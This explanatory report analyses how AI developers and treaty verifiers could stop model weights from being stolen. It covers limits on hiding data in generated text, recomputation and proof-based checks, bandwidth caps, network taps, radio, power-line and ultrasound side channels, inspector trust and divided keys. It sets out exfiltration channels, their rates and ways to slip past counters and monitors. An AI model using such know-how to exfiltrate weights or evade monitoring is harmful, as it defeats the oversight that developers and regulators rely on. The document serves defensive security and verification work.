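hidden bits ≤ log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + log₂ n₃ + …, with one term for each token

A position in the answer where only one token passes the check can't carry hidden data. A position where two tokens pass can carry one bit, one with eight can carry three, and a free choice from the whole vocabulary can carry about 16. The paper estimates that about 2% of positions in its tests allowed more than one token, usually two. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer could hide about 20 bits, compared with 16,000 if the thief could choose every token freely. This limit holds for any method of hiding data.

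### How much does recomputation slow a thief?

The team tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They generated up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, they report that a thief who wants to avoid detection can use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. If the model is 1 TB and the service sends 1 TB of text a day, the theft takes more than 200 days instead of one. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse.

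The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result: below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. At 1%, the server would wrongly mark about five tokens as dangerous in an honest 500-token answer, while at 0.01% it would wrongly mark one token in every twenty such answers. At either rate, a single flagged token is not evidence of theft, so the developer has to add up flags by customer, by machine or over time. The paper doesn't specify how to do this because the method depends on how the thief spreads the data.

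The 200-fold figure compares recomputation with no defence, where a thief could send raw weights in place of answers. Even a basic filter would catch that. A thief who has to write natural-looking text is already slower, because he cannot hide more information than such text contains. The shared-model compression tests shrank text to between 9% and 18% of its size, which gives an upper limit on that information.

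| What the thief faces | Time to steal a 1 TB model through 1 TB of answers a day |
|---|---|
| No check on content | 1 day |
| Must write natural-looking text | At least 5 to 10 days |
| Recomputation, with 0.5% leakage | 200 days |
| Recomputation, but he compresses the weights tenfold | 20 days |

Against a careful thief, recomputation reduces leakage by a factor of at most 20 to 40. That is still a large reduction, and according to the paper, the real leakage would probably be well below its limit because a thief would struggle to use every open position.

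However, the team measured the open positions only in honest answers to ordinary prompts and did not test an attack. An accomplice who chooses the prompts could look for ones where two tokens are often about equally likely, and the paper names this attack as an open problem. The largest model tested was far smaller than the biggest commercial ones. The experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft text that the large one checks. Some versions accept any draft token that is probable enough, which would let a thief hide more data in the answers.

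Developers could also reduce the variation itself. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that replays its own tokens in a fixed order of calculation and releases them only if they match. This is meant to give users reproducible answers, but a service that worked this way would also leave fewer innocent mismatches in which a thief could hide stolen weights.

Checking a random sample of answers takes little computing power. If 1% of answers contain text that would fail the check, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. That is a tiny share of the 500 million answers produced each day by a service that sends out 1 TB a day in answers of 2 kB each. Speed is the harder problem, because an overnight check would come too late to stop a thief who takes the whole model within a day and doesn't mind being caught. The paper suggests that a developer could hold answers back until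 they pass the check and regenerate any that fail. Doing that for all traffic would take at least a tenth to a third as much computing power as writing the answers, and customers would wait longer.

For a verifier, the check on content complements the cap on volume by limiting a stealthy thief to about 0.5% of the cap. Under a cap of 1 MB per second, stealing 1 TB would then take more than six years instead of 12 days, or about eight months if the thief compresses the weights tenfold. This could suit a public service that cannot operate under a very low cap. However, the 0.5% limit is less reliable than the cap, because it depends on trustworthy software, logs and seeds, while the cap is a physical property of the line.

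Like the cap, the check does little to protect small files. Half a percent of 1 TB is 5 GB a day, enough for a 100 MB adapter to leave in about half an hour. The paper also describes a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected place and then needs only the key. The check allows enough leakage for a key to leave in a modest number of answers.

### Who holds the trusted machine?

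In the paper, the developer runs the verification server to protect itself from intruders. But an outsider may suspect the developer itself, or its government, and a server the developer controls is then weak evidence. The verifier needs to know what the server runs, but the developer will not let it leave the enclave because it holds a complete copy of the weights. It might work for the verifier to supply the server, for both sides to inspect and seal it inside the enclave, and for only a verdict to come out. The paper likewise suggests blocking everything the server sends except its decisions, since the server would otherwise be another place to steal the weights from.

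The verifier must also be sure that the reference weights are the right ones. The developer can commit to them with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and the machine can check its copy against the hash whenever it starts. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the verifier can't tell from the hash alone whether it belongs to the model they care about, so someone they trust has to record it when the model is assessed or declared.

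The log is probably the weakest point. A dishonest developer could send altered answers to an accomplice and record the unaltered ones, and the verification server would approve every record. The recording device must therefore sit on the outgoing line, where the developer cannot route traffic around it, and sign each record with a key that only it holds. It must also read the text before encryption, so a regulator's or foreign inspector's equipment would handle customers' private conversations. The paper proposes replacing customers' names with pseudonyms that change regularly, but the text would still be readable inside the device.

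The verifier has to control the random draw that selects which answers the machine will check, so that the developer cannot predict them. The seeds need similar protection. The paper's threat model at first allows the accomplice to choose them, but an appendix on trust rules this out, because anyone who can pick seeds, or retry until a convenient one comes up, can choose among answers that all look legitimate. Customers of such a service therefore could not set their own seeds.

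Rival states have reason to distrust machines the other side built. The paper suggests using several verification servers, run by independent teams in separate environments. Under a treaty, each side could provide one. That would help against a rigged server, but every extra server adds another copy of the weights.

A domestic regulator has an easier task and could also use the same scores to check which model is answering. In *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper led by Karvonen, the method detected that a provider had secretly switched to a version of the model stored at 4 bits per parameter. It distinguished the two versions almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output, and the provider had to send nothing extra.

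### A proof instead of a second copy

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic file that lets anyone check that a model's answer was computed correctly without learning anything about the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an overview of work on verifying AI, lists such proofs beside recomputation and confidential computing, a less compute-intensive alternative. Proofs of a language model's answers were long too slow to be practical. In 2025, Rinberg and his co-authors put the time needed at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

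On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a much faster research prototype. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes the procedure. The provider first commits to the weights, producing a 6.5 MB file that identifies the model. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The provider then generates a proof for each request, which anyone with the commitment, the question and the reply can check.

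Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. These are its own measurements:

| Measure | FlashProve's reported figure |
|---|---|
| Speed on one Nvidia H100 chip | About 110 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with ordinary processing on the same kind of chip | 72 times, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load |
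| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds with 24 threads, 21 seconds with one |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds. But proving one request in a hundred would still add between 72% and 94% to the chip time spent on processing, whereas recomputing one in a hundred adds about 1% at most.

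A valid proof shows that a version of the committed model that calculates with whole numbers and always takes its most probable token would have produced the tokens at the checked positions. If the proof covered every token, only one answer to each question would be acceptable, so the wording could not carry hidden data. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the proof covered one generated token per request in the main benchmark. However, Anthropic saw no measurable loss of speed when it checked every token of the reply.

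Ordinary services don't run models this way. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies generated with conventional, rounding arithmetic to the whole-number model's top choices, and none matched at every position. To use exact proofs, a developer would have to serve customers with the whole-number version and give up random variation in the answers. FlashProve also has a looser mode that allows some deviation, but allowing more deviation lets a thief hide more data in the answers.

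The proofs are also too big to send out through a cap. An 18.78 MB proof is roughly 4,000 to 9,000 times larger than the 1,024 tokens it covers, which take up about 2 kB at two bytes per token or 4 to 5 kB as plain English text. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day would produce about 9 million GB of proofs, and a connection fast enough to send them could also send out a 1 TB model in about ten seconds. If only proofs were sent, a cap of 1 MB per second would let out 4,600 a day, and a cap of 10 kB per second would let out 46.

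The verifier would therefore have to check the proofs inside the boundary and let only the results out. This is easier to arrange than recomputation, because the checking machine needs no weights or AI chips. An inspector could bring an ordinary computer and the 6.5 MB commitment, at little risk to the developer, since the computer would never hold the model. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the developer's prover either, since a false proof should fail. The log would still be a problem, because a proof about a logged answer doesn't help if the customer received a different one.

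FlashProve is also some way from real use. It handles only requests of up to 1,024 tokens, much shorter than many conversations, and only mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Infobae adds that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later. Anthropic used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove the method's security, but does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A slower checker written in Lean has given the same result as the fast one on every test proof so far.

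### Training a rival on honest answers

Neither method stops distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers without taking its weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can also do it by opening accounts and asking questions. The answers it receives are genuine, so they would pass recomputation and their proofs would be valid.

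In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It said they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported them in *Fortune* as allegations and placed them in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

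A cap would hardly have slowed such a campaign. At 2 kB per answer, 16 million answers come to 32 GB, which is less than an hour's traffic for a service sending out 1 TB a day. Longer answers would raise the total, but it would still be small beside the traffic of a large public service. Other countermeasures, listed in the 2025 paper on recomputation, include limiting how much each customer can ask and withholding the probabilities behind each token. They also depend on knowing who the customers are, and the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's case averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each.

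## How could an inspector confirm the cap without trusting the lab's equipment?

To rely on an egress cap, a verifier has to confirm that the limiting device passes no more data than the developer claims, that every outgoing line runs through that device, and that data has no other way out of the enclave. The first is the easiest to check. The other two require showing that something is absent, such as a hidden transmitter in a server, and they take most of the effort.

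### Measuring the rate

An inspector can disconnect the device from the enclave, feed it dummy data at the highest rate it accepts, and measure how much comes out. This only shows how the device behaves that day with that input. If the device runs software, a hidden setting could lift the limit when a particular message arrives, and dummy data would never trigger it.

A limit is more convincing if it comes from a part that contains no software. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most data that any line can carry:

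bits per second ≤ bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

Bandwidth is the range of frequencies the line passes, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the signal's strength relative to the background noise. Suppose an electrical filter on the outgoing line blocks everything above 10 kHz, and the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise. No equipment at either end can send more than about 67,000 bits per second, or 8 kB per second. If a thief makes the signal 10,000 times stronger, the maximum rate only triples, because it grows with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Real filters let a little through at higher frequencies, so the inspector has to measure how much gets through there too.

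An ordinary serial connection, the kind older computers used for modems, is another slow link. At its common top speed of 115,200 bits per second, it sends about 1 GB a day. But the speed depends on the chips at each end, which someone could replace, so the inspector would have to examine and seal them.

Checking is simpler if incoming and outgoing data use separate lines. Questions can then enter through a fast data diode, and only the outgoing line needs a cap. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a diode with a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the receiving end. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards, and fibre splitters on the line let the developer watch for any signal in that direction.

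A splitter is also the simplest way to keep measuring between visits. In one common type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light from one passes into the other. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. If the verifier puts one on the outgoing line and attaches their own counter, they don't have to rely on the developer's. The counter may miss data that a thief hides in the light, for example in an extra colour or in its polarisation. A converter that turns the light into an electrical signal and back again can remove this hidden data and pass on only the ordinary bits.

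### Taps at the edge of the building

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a line. The verifier would want taps on all lines between the data centre and the outside world. For a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the materials would cost $885,000.

The calculation starts with a group of 256 Nvidia processors that together write 385,000 tokens a second. Each token takes about 250 bytes to send, because the usual format for streaming answers wraps each one in labels. A site with 200,000 processors would send out about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya allows for 100 times as much traffic, and handling it would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. Together they would cost about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI, a research organisation,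 estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. That total excludes installation, guards and inspectors' time.

A line that carries 600 gigabits per second could send out a 1 TB model in 13 seconds, so a tap there would record a theft without slowing it. If the enclave sent out only the text, at 2 bytes per token, and a machine outside added the labels, the traffic would shrink 125-fold, which leaves room for a tight cap.

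Taps of this kind already work at scale. Cankaya's main example is the German stock exchange, which uses 60 of them to record all its traffic with timestamps because financial regulators require such records. However, the exchange controls its own building, while a foreign inspectorate's taps would be in a building the developer controls.

A thief could also hide data in the timing of packets, which a simple counter would miss. Researchers at Rice University have used a programmable switch to build a device that removes hidden signals from packets' timing and labels. For a treaty, Cankaya would want fixed hardware with the same functions, but nobody has built it yet. Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits per second could still get past such a device, and at that rate stealing 1 TB would take about 2,500 years. Nobody has tested this figure on real traffic, and Cankaya calls it the most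 important unknown in judging whether taps at the edge are enough.

### Finding every line

A data centre has several internal networks, such as one linking the processors, one for storage and one for maintenance staff, but only a few fibres leave the building. An inspector can trace each of these fibres by hand from the wall to the cap and seal the junctions. To confirm that no other fibres leave, the inspector also needs the building's plans and permission to look behind panels and under floors.

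Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes what happens when inspectors get neither. The two countries were rehearsing how a state without nuclear weapons could check that another state was dismantling its nuclear arsenal. In December 2010, Norwegian specialists played inspectors from the fictional country of Luvania, and British staff played their hosts at a weapons site in Torland, also fictional. The exercise took place in a building of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The organisers had told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help.

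Because the hosts withheld the building's plans and restricted where the inspectors could go, the inspectors could not identify routes for secretly removing nuclear material. The hosts also would not say how the storage containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would work. They knew too little about the room to rule out that the hosts could fake a radiation reading. Fire and explosives rules cut their time further.

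The two countries concluded that the parties should exchange a great deal of information before any visit, agree on exact procedures and plan for several visits. They expected improvised visits to be of little value because a nervous host restricts them too heavily. The hosts and inspectors in this exercise came from friendly countries and wanted it to succeed. An AI developer would have more to fear from showing a rival state's inspectors a map of its cables.

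An inspector would have less to map at a simpler site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that only run finished models and reach SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale. The design divides each site into strictly separated parts with one-way diodes between them. Engineers would use formal verification, a form of mathematical proof, to show that the rules for passing data between parts work as intended. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, but now considers such sites possible with proven technology because the design allows only limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next steps are detailed design and prototypes, so the claim that these sites can reach SL5 still needs testing.

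Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reached similar choices by starting from the losses they wanted to prevent and cutting every unnecessary feature. Their data centre runs like a factory. It has no networking, tolerates delays, accepts few kinds of delivery and keeps very few people on site. They see limited promise in the usual approach of adding controls to general-purpose equipment. Both designs aim to protect the owner from outsiders, but they would also help an inspector, because an unexplained cable is much easier to notice in a room that should contain only two, as is an unexplained visitor at a site that expects one delivery a month.

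Deliveries matter because people can carry data past the cap, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB. Staff also have to remove disks and servers that fail. Cankaya would have the verifier continuously monitor who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch. The verifier could also require staff to destroy every failed disk on site.

Equipment that has to leave intact could go through a memory wipe, which Cankaya discusses as a way to expose undeclared computing. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data and then asks for random pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for anything else. Filling the working memory of a group of racks takes tens of minutes, while filling solid-state drives takes hours. These drives also have spare capacity that ordinary commands cannot reach, and Cankaya leaves open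 what a cheat could do with it.

### Radio, power lines and pipes

A sealed room with one capped cable still has power lines, cooling pipes and walls, and each can carry a signal. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these paths and suggests how to restrict them. The rates below come from experiments that MIRI cites, mostly over short distances. The times are for sending 1 TB without compression.

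| Path | Hidden hardware inside? | Rate in the experiment | Time to send 1 TB | MIRI's proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | No | 100,000 bits per second | 2.5 years | Sheet-metal enclosure and radio jamming |
| Changes in a processor's power use, read from the power line | No | 1,000 bits per second | 250 years | Filters and electrical noise on the line |
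| Magnetic fields, through a metal cage | No | 40 bits per second | 6,300 years | None: too slow to matter |
| Ultrasound through air, over 6 m | Yes | 180,000 bits per second | 1.4 years | Metal panels, sensors and inspection |
| Ultrasound through steel and water | Yes | 4 million bits per second | 23 days | A break in the water column |
| Ultrasound through 6 cm of steel | Yes | 17 million bits per second | 5 days | Air gaps and vibration-damping mounts |

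An intruder who has broken in over the network can use only the equipment already there, which rules out the ultrasound paths because they need special transducers. The inspected party can install whatever it likes before the inspectors arrive and can put a receiver in the next room. A domestic auditor who mainly worries about hackers could therefore concentrate on radio and power lines. A rival state inspecting the lab has to consider every path in the table and also look for optical fibre less than a millimetre thick, which can be hidden inside almost any solid object.

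MIRI would accept a total leak of a few thousand bits per second through these paths, because blocking them completely would cost far more. In its example, a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each is 560 billion bits, which would take more than three and a half years to send out at 5,000 bits per second. A 1 TB model would take about 50 years.

A thief who compressed the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, could copy out the 70-billion-parameter model in only about six months. MIRI draws its boundary around a group of eight racks, and a large site has hundreds of such groups. If 100 of them run the same model and each leaks 5 kbit/s, a thief can take a different piece from each and finish in 13 days, even without compression. MIRI wrote mainly about agreements on what AI chips may do, where this leak matters less because a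 few thousand bits per second per group is little use for secretly training a model. A verifier worried about theft has to add up the leaks from the whole site or put a second barrier around the building.

A small leak is also safe only if no encrypted copy of the weights exists outside the enclave. Anyone with such a copy would need only the key to decrypt it, and a 256-bit key leaks in about a twentieth of a second at 5 kbit/s.

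The proposed defences use the same formula as the slow line, reducing the signal with metal and filters and raising the noise with jammers. To hold a radio channel 1 GHz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. MIRI says some enclosures built to an American intelligence standard already weaken radio signals 10 billion-fold. But racks of AI chips need openings for cold air and thick cables, so MIRI suggests a cheaper metal box with bent ducts and jammers inside. The verifier would also install sensors to detect suspicious signals. Since the verifier controls the jammer, they can switch it off for an instant to listen, or subtract its noise from the sensor's reading. An attacker who doesn't know the noise in advance can't subtract it.

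Power cables are the hardest case. A filter has to let the mains current through, and commercial filters also pass signals up to about 10 kHz. If the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10,000 bits per second, and the 64 cables of one group can carry 640,000. MIRI thinks deliberate noise on the cables could reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still use up more than half of a 5 kbit/s allowance.

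Some of the other measures are simple. Cooling water can fall through open air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts any sound travelling along the pipe. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if somebody drilled up through the floor from a tunnel.

MIRI estimates that the components would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. The range is wide because manufacturers currently make suitable power filters in small numbers, largely by hand.

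### What the side-channel plan assumes

The plan assumes a covert adversary, meaning an opponent who will cheat only if he expects to get away with it. A hacker normally has the advantage because he can keep failing until he succeeds once. But if a state wants to keep a treaty alive, being caught once would ruin the treaty, and every extra sensor raises the risk of being caught.

This reasonably describes a state that wants to run forbidden experiments for years, but it fits the theft of weights less well. A government that has decided to leave the treaty anyway may not mind being discovered. The alarms would be little use against it, although the metal, filters and noise would still slow it down for as long as the guards kept control of the site.

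This approach also assumes that someone will stop the inspected party from opening the enclosures or cutting the sensors' wires. MIRI suggests multinational guards, cameras and unannounced inspections. The estimate for components does not include the cost of these measures.

Inspectors also have to find hidden hardware, and they cannot open everything, so MIRI proposes random sampling. If a fraction p of the machines contains something illicit and the inspectors examine n of them, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the examination never misses. With p at 1% and a sample of 300, the chance is 95%. Sampling works well for superficial checks, such as running a jammer inside each enclosure and measuring how much signal leaks out, because inspectors could check most of the site this way.

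Dismantling a sample of racks works much worse for finding one transmitter. A thief may need to alter only a single rack, which is 0.1% of the racks at a site with 1,000. If inspectors take ten racks apart, they have a 1% chance of finding the altered one, and MIRI says each such inspection would destroy or disassemble tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The threat of dismantling therefore deters a thief who needs one transmitter far less than a cheat who has to alter many machines.

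MIRI's survey, which took three weeks, recommends that treaty members build a prototype and attack it before trusting the design. It leaves open whether dismantling favours the inspector or the cheat. Published experiments support the rates in the table well, but the claim that the whole arrangement would keep leaks to a few thousand bits per second is a judgement that nobody has yet tested on a working data centre.

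### Equipment that both sides can trust

Every meter, sensor and jammer in these plans is a device that one side brings into the other's building. Nuclear arms-control specialists divide the problem of trusting such devices into authentication and certification. In authentication, the inspector makes sure that the device is genuine and reports accurately. In certification, the host makes sure that it does only what the parties agreed, so that it cannot record or transmit secrets. These jobs conflict because the inspector wants to keep hold of the device from the factory until installation and examine it afterwards, while the host wants to examine it alone beforehand and never let it leave.

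Warhead inspectors face a further difficulty because the measurement itself is secret. Their solution is an information barrier, a device that takes in the full measurement but shows only whether it meets an agreed criterion. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. It measures the gamma rays from a piece of plutonium and reports only whether the ratio of two types of plutonium atom is above an agreed threshold, because a weapons state may regard the exact ratio as secret.

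The teams used standard commercial parts and wrote the program twice, once in a high-level language and once in low-level instructions close to what the processor executes, to find out whether one version was easier to authenticate. They tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in autumn 2012, changed it to improve its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014. Norway and the United Kingdom report that it can identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they call it a research tool and say several factors would make it hard to use in real inspections.

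They concluded from the project that designing equipment jointly, to a thorough written specification, can help both sides trust it. But a joint design doesn't prove that the installed unit matches it. One remedy is for the manufacturer to make many identical units and for the inspector to choose at random which one to install and which ones to take apart. Suppose the host supplies 20 units, and the inspector installs one and dismantles the other 19. If the host has tampered with one unit, there is a 5% chance that it is the one installed and a 95% chance that the tampering is discovered. If the host has tampered with more than one, discovery is certain. The host can use the same method to check units that the inspector supplies.

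All this depends on recognising a tampered unit after opening it, which is doubtful for microchips. Researchers have altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, and the change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Such implants remain a weakness, including any in hardware that the developer bought in good faith. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

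Cankaya's answer is to stop looking for a chip that both sides trust. Each side uses its own electronics, and the only shared parts are ones without any, such as glass splitters and diodes. For a cap, this could work as follows:

1. A splitter on the outgoing line sends one copy of the traffic to the verifier's counter and another to the developer's.
2. The verifier's counter reports a daily total over a fibre that also has a splitter, so the developer sees every bit of the report and can compare it with its own count.
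3. The developer's equipment receives the report and sends it on at a fixed time, which removes anything hidden in the light or the timing.
4. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's counter, which checks that the developer has forwarded the report unchanged.

To cheat, the developer would have to make the verifier's own counter produce a plausible false total. To spy, the verifier would have to hide secrets in a number that the developer has already calculated. Some leakage remains, because the verifier's counter could send a wrong total on purpose, and the resulting dispute would convey one bit. Cankaya would have the parties agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate. They also need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch is accidental, since accusing a country of cheating over a broken counter could end the agreement.

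The nuclear methods are easier to apply to a cap in some ways and harder in others. A daily total is less sensitive than the composition of a warhead, and the counter can measure encrypted traffic without reading it, so it barely needs an information barrier. Testing is also easier, because inspectors can make as much dummy data as they like, while plutonium is hard to get. But a warhead measurement is brief, whereas a counter has to stay trustworthy for years in a building the lab owns. An opponent can also choose the data that reaches the counter and could hide commands in it, which isn't possible with plutonium. That is a good reason to keep software out of anything that touches the line.

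Recomputing the model's answers depends much more on the nuclear experience, because the verifier's machine holds the weights and even a few leaked bits could matter. Cankaya would use at least three sets of hardware from different sources and release a verdict only if they agree.

### Could the inspectors be spies?

A rival state's inspectors could pass on what they learn about the site's defences and could also leave devices behind. MIRI's plan would put a foreign state's sensors and radio transmitters next to the racks that hold the weights, where such equipment would be most useful to a spy.

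Harack and colleagues reply that the verifier's equipment can have a very narrow purpose. They designed their proposals for governments that want to keep their military and intelligence uses of AI secret. Even so, they think that verifying rules about computing in data centres, which they consider impossible today, could be possible within a few years if states made a serious effort. They would combine special-purpose hardware in each data centre with one shared facility that both sides have checked. This approach suits the cap because the verifier needs only a few facts, such as the rate and the state of the seals, and simple devices with open designs can report them.

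The reply works better for equipment than for people. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded from their exercises that foreign personnel can enter sensitive nuclear sites without compromising national security. They also suggested that a host can reveal some details of its physical protection and then change its arrangements to compensate. But some inspectors in those exercises left without answers because their hosts had protected so much.

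MIRI's proposal has a similar conflict. The verifier would keep the sensitivity of its sensors secret, so that a cheater wouldn't know how well to hide. But the host can't certify a sensor without knowing what it can detect. The host might still accept the sensor if its only outgoing wire carried an alarm signal, as Cankaya proposes, and the host could monitor that wire.

Timing inspections carefully could also reduce the risk. Inspectors can check the cap itself in the room where the cables leave the building, without going near the racks. They have to go inside to look for hidden exits, and the best time is before the developer brings in any weights. At a new site, they could search the enclave, open any machines they chose and seal the doors before the weights arrived. After that, a foreign inspector would have to enter only if a seal broke, an alarm sounded or new equipment came in. At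 a site already in use, the developer would have to shut down and wipe each part before the search, and would lose the income from that part in the meantime.

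## What does requiring several people's consent achieve, and what can be checked?

An egress cap does not stop someone from walking out with an encrypted drive, so the weights on the drive are only as safe as the decryption key. If one employee holds the key, a thief need only bribe, blackmail or impersonate that person. With multi-party authorisation, one person's consent is not enough. RAND asks for it at SL3 and above. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for that level, which RAND expects developers can adopt within six to 12 months.

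A developer that claims to have a two-person rule could mean one of three things. It may have a written policy that tells staff not to handle the weights alone, which does nothing to stop someone who ignores it. It may have software that carries out a request only after a second person approves it, which an administrator may be able to switch off. Or it may have encrypted the weights and divided the key so that no one person can decrypt them.

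| Arrangement | What it takes to get around it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | One person who ignores it | The text and the sign-in sheets |
| Approval step in software | One administrator who can change the program, or an emergency override | The settings on the day, and a trial request with only one approver |
| Divided key | Enough key holders acting together, or a copy of the weights that the key does not protect | The creation of the key, the device that holds it, and a trial with too few holders |

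### Dividing a key

Threshold secret sharing splits a key into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1.

Suppose the key is the number 5, and any three holders should be able to rebuild it. The developer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and writes a parabola that equals 5 when x is zero:

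f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

The first four holders receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 19, f(3) = 32 and f(4) = 49. Only one parabola passes through any three of these points, and its value at zero is the key. The first three holders can therefore compute the key as 3 × 10 − 3 × 19 + 32 = 5. Two holders can't work out the key, because for almost any possible key, some parabola fits both their points.

With ordinary whole numbers, two holders could still work out that the key is odd, because twice the first share minus the second is 1, and this result always differs from the key by an even number. Real systems avoid the leak by using remainders after division by a large prime number. Every key is then equally likely to two holders, no matter how long they work on their shares.

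Whoever creates the shares knows the whole key. Developers can avoid this with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them only under set rules. The HSM generates the key internally and writes each share to a separate smart card.

An HSM can enforce a quorum, the minimum number of cardholders who must take part, in two ways. It can store the key only in encrypted form, so that it can't be used until enough cards are present to decrypt it. Or it can store the usable key and have its built-in software count how many cardholders have logged in. An inspector who watches three people insert their cards can't tell which method the HSM uses, but with the second, a software flaw could let one person use the key alone.

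An HSM is too small to hold a large model, so it protects only the key that decrypts the weights. RAND recommended developing similar devices specialised for machine learning. It also warned that skilled state attackers can break into such hardware, for example by drilling into it, freezing it, applying acid or feeding it irregular clock signals. An HSM therefore still needs a locked room and guards.

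### The odds with independent holders

Suppose ten people hold shares, and each has the same chance p of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of the n holders are corrupt is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

| Shares needed | Chance that enough of the ten are corrupt, if p is 1% | The same, if p is 5% |
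|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.43% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 0.011% | 1.2% |

The figures for p are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many employees of AI developers are corrupt. If p is 1%, requiring two holders instead of one reduces the risk about 22-fold, and requiring three instead of one reduces it about 840-fold.

The protection gained by requiring several people's consent also depends on how many people are able to give it. If any two approvers are enough, and each independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 26% with 100 approvers and 1.7% with 20. Some of RAND's experts said that weights cannot be secure unless developers cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unfeasible.

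A higher quorum also makes it easier to lose the key. If all ten shares are needed, one lost card makes the weights unreadable, but with a quorum of three, the key can still be recovered after seven cards are lost. Developers can guard against this with a second way to recover the key, but a thief can use it too. At SL5, RAND would forbid such recovery systems, so the developer would have to accept a small risk of locking itself out.

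### When the holders are not independent

The calculation understates the risk if one cause can corrupt several holders at once. Key holders usually share an employer. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the chief executive orders them to release the key and they all obey. With a quorum of three, the total risk rises from 0.011% to about 0.11%. Raising the quorum to five would almost eliminate the risk of holders being corrupted independently, but the total would still be about 0.1%.

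The same person may also have chosen several of the holders. If one manager chose three of the ten, and this manager has a 1% chance of being a foreign agent who would choose accomplices, the risk is at least 1%, about 90 times the figure in the table. RAND describes capable states training agents before the agents apply for sensitive jobs. Because many organisations look for similar candidates, a state can use people it trained long before it chose a target.

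A spy who recruits existing staff can also exploit beliefs they share. RAND notes that he doesn't have to say whom he works for and can adjust his story to the employee's beliefs. He can tell an employee who wants slower AI progress that the theft would slow it, and the same story may work on colleagues who agree. But each additional person he approaches may report him. If each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, he has an 80% chance of approaching one person without being reported, but only a 51% chance of approaching three.

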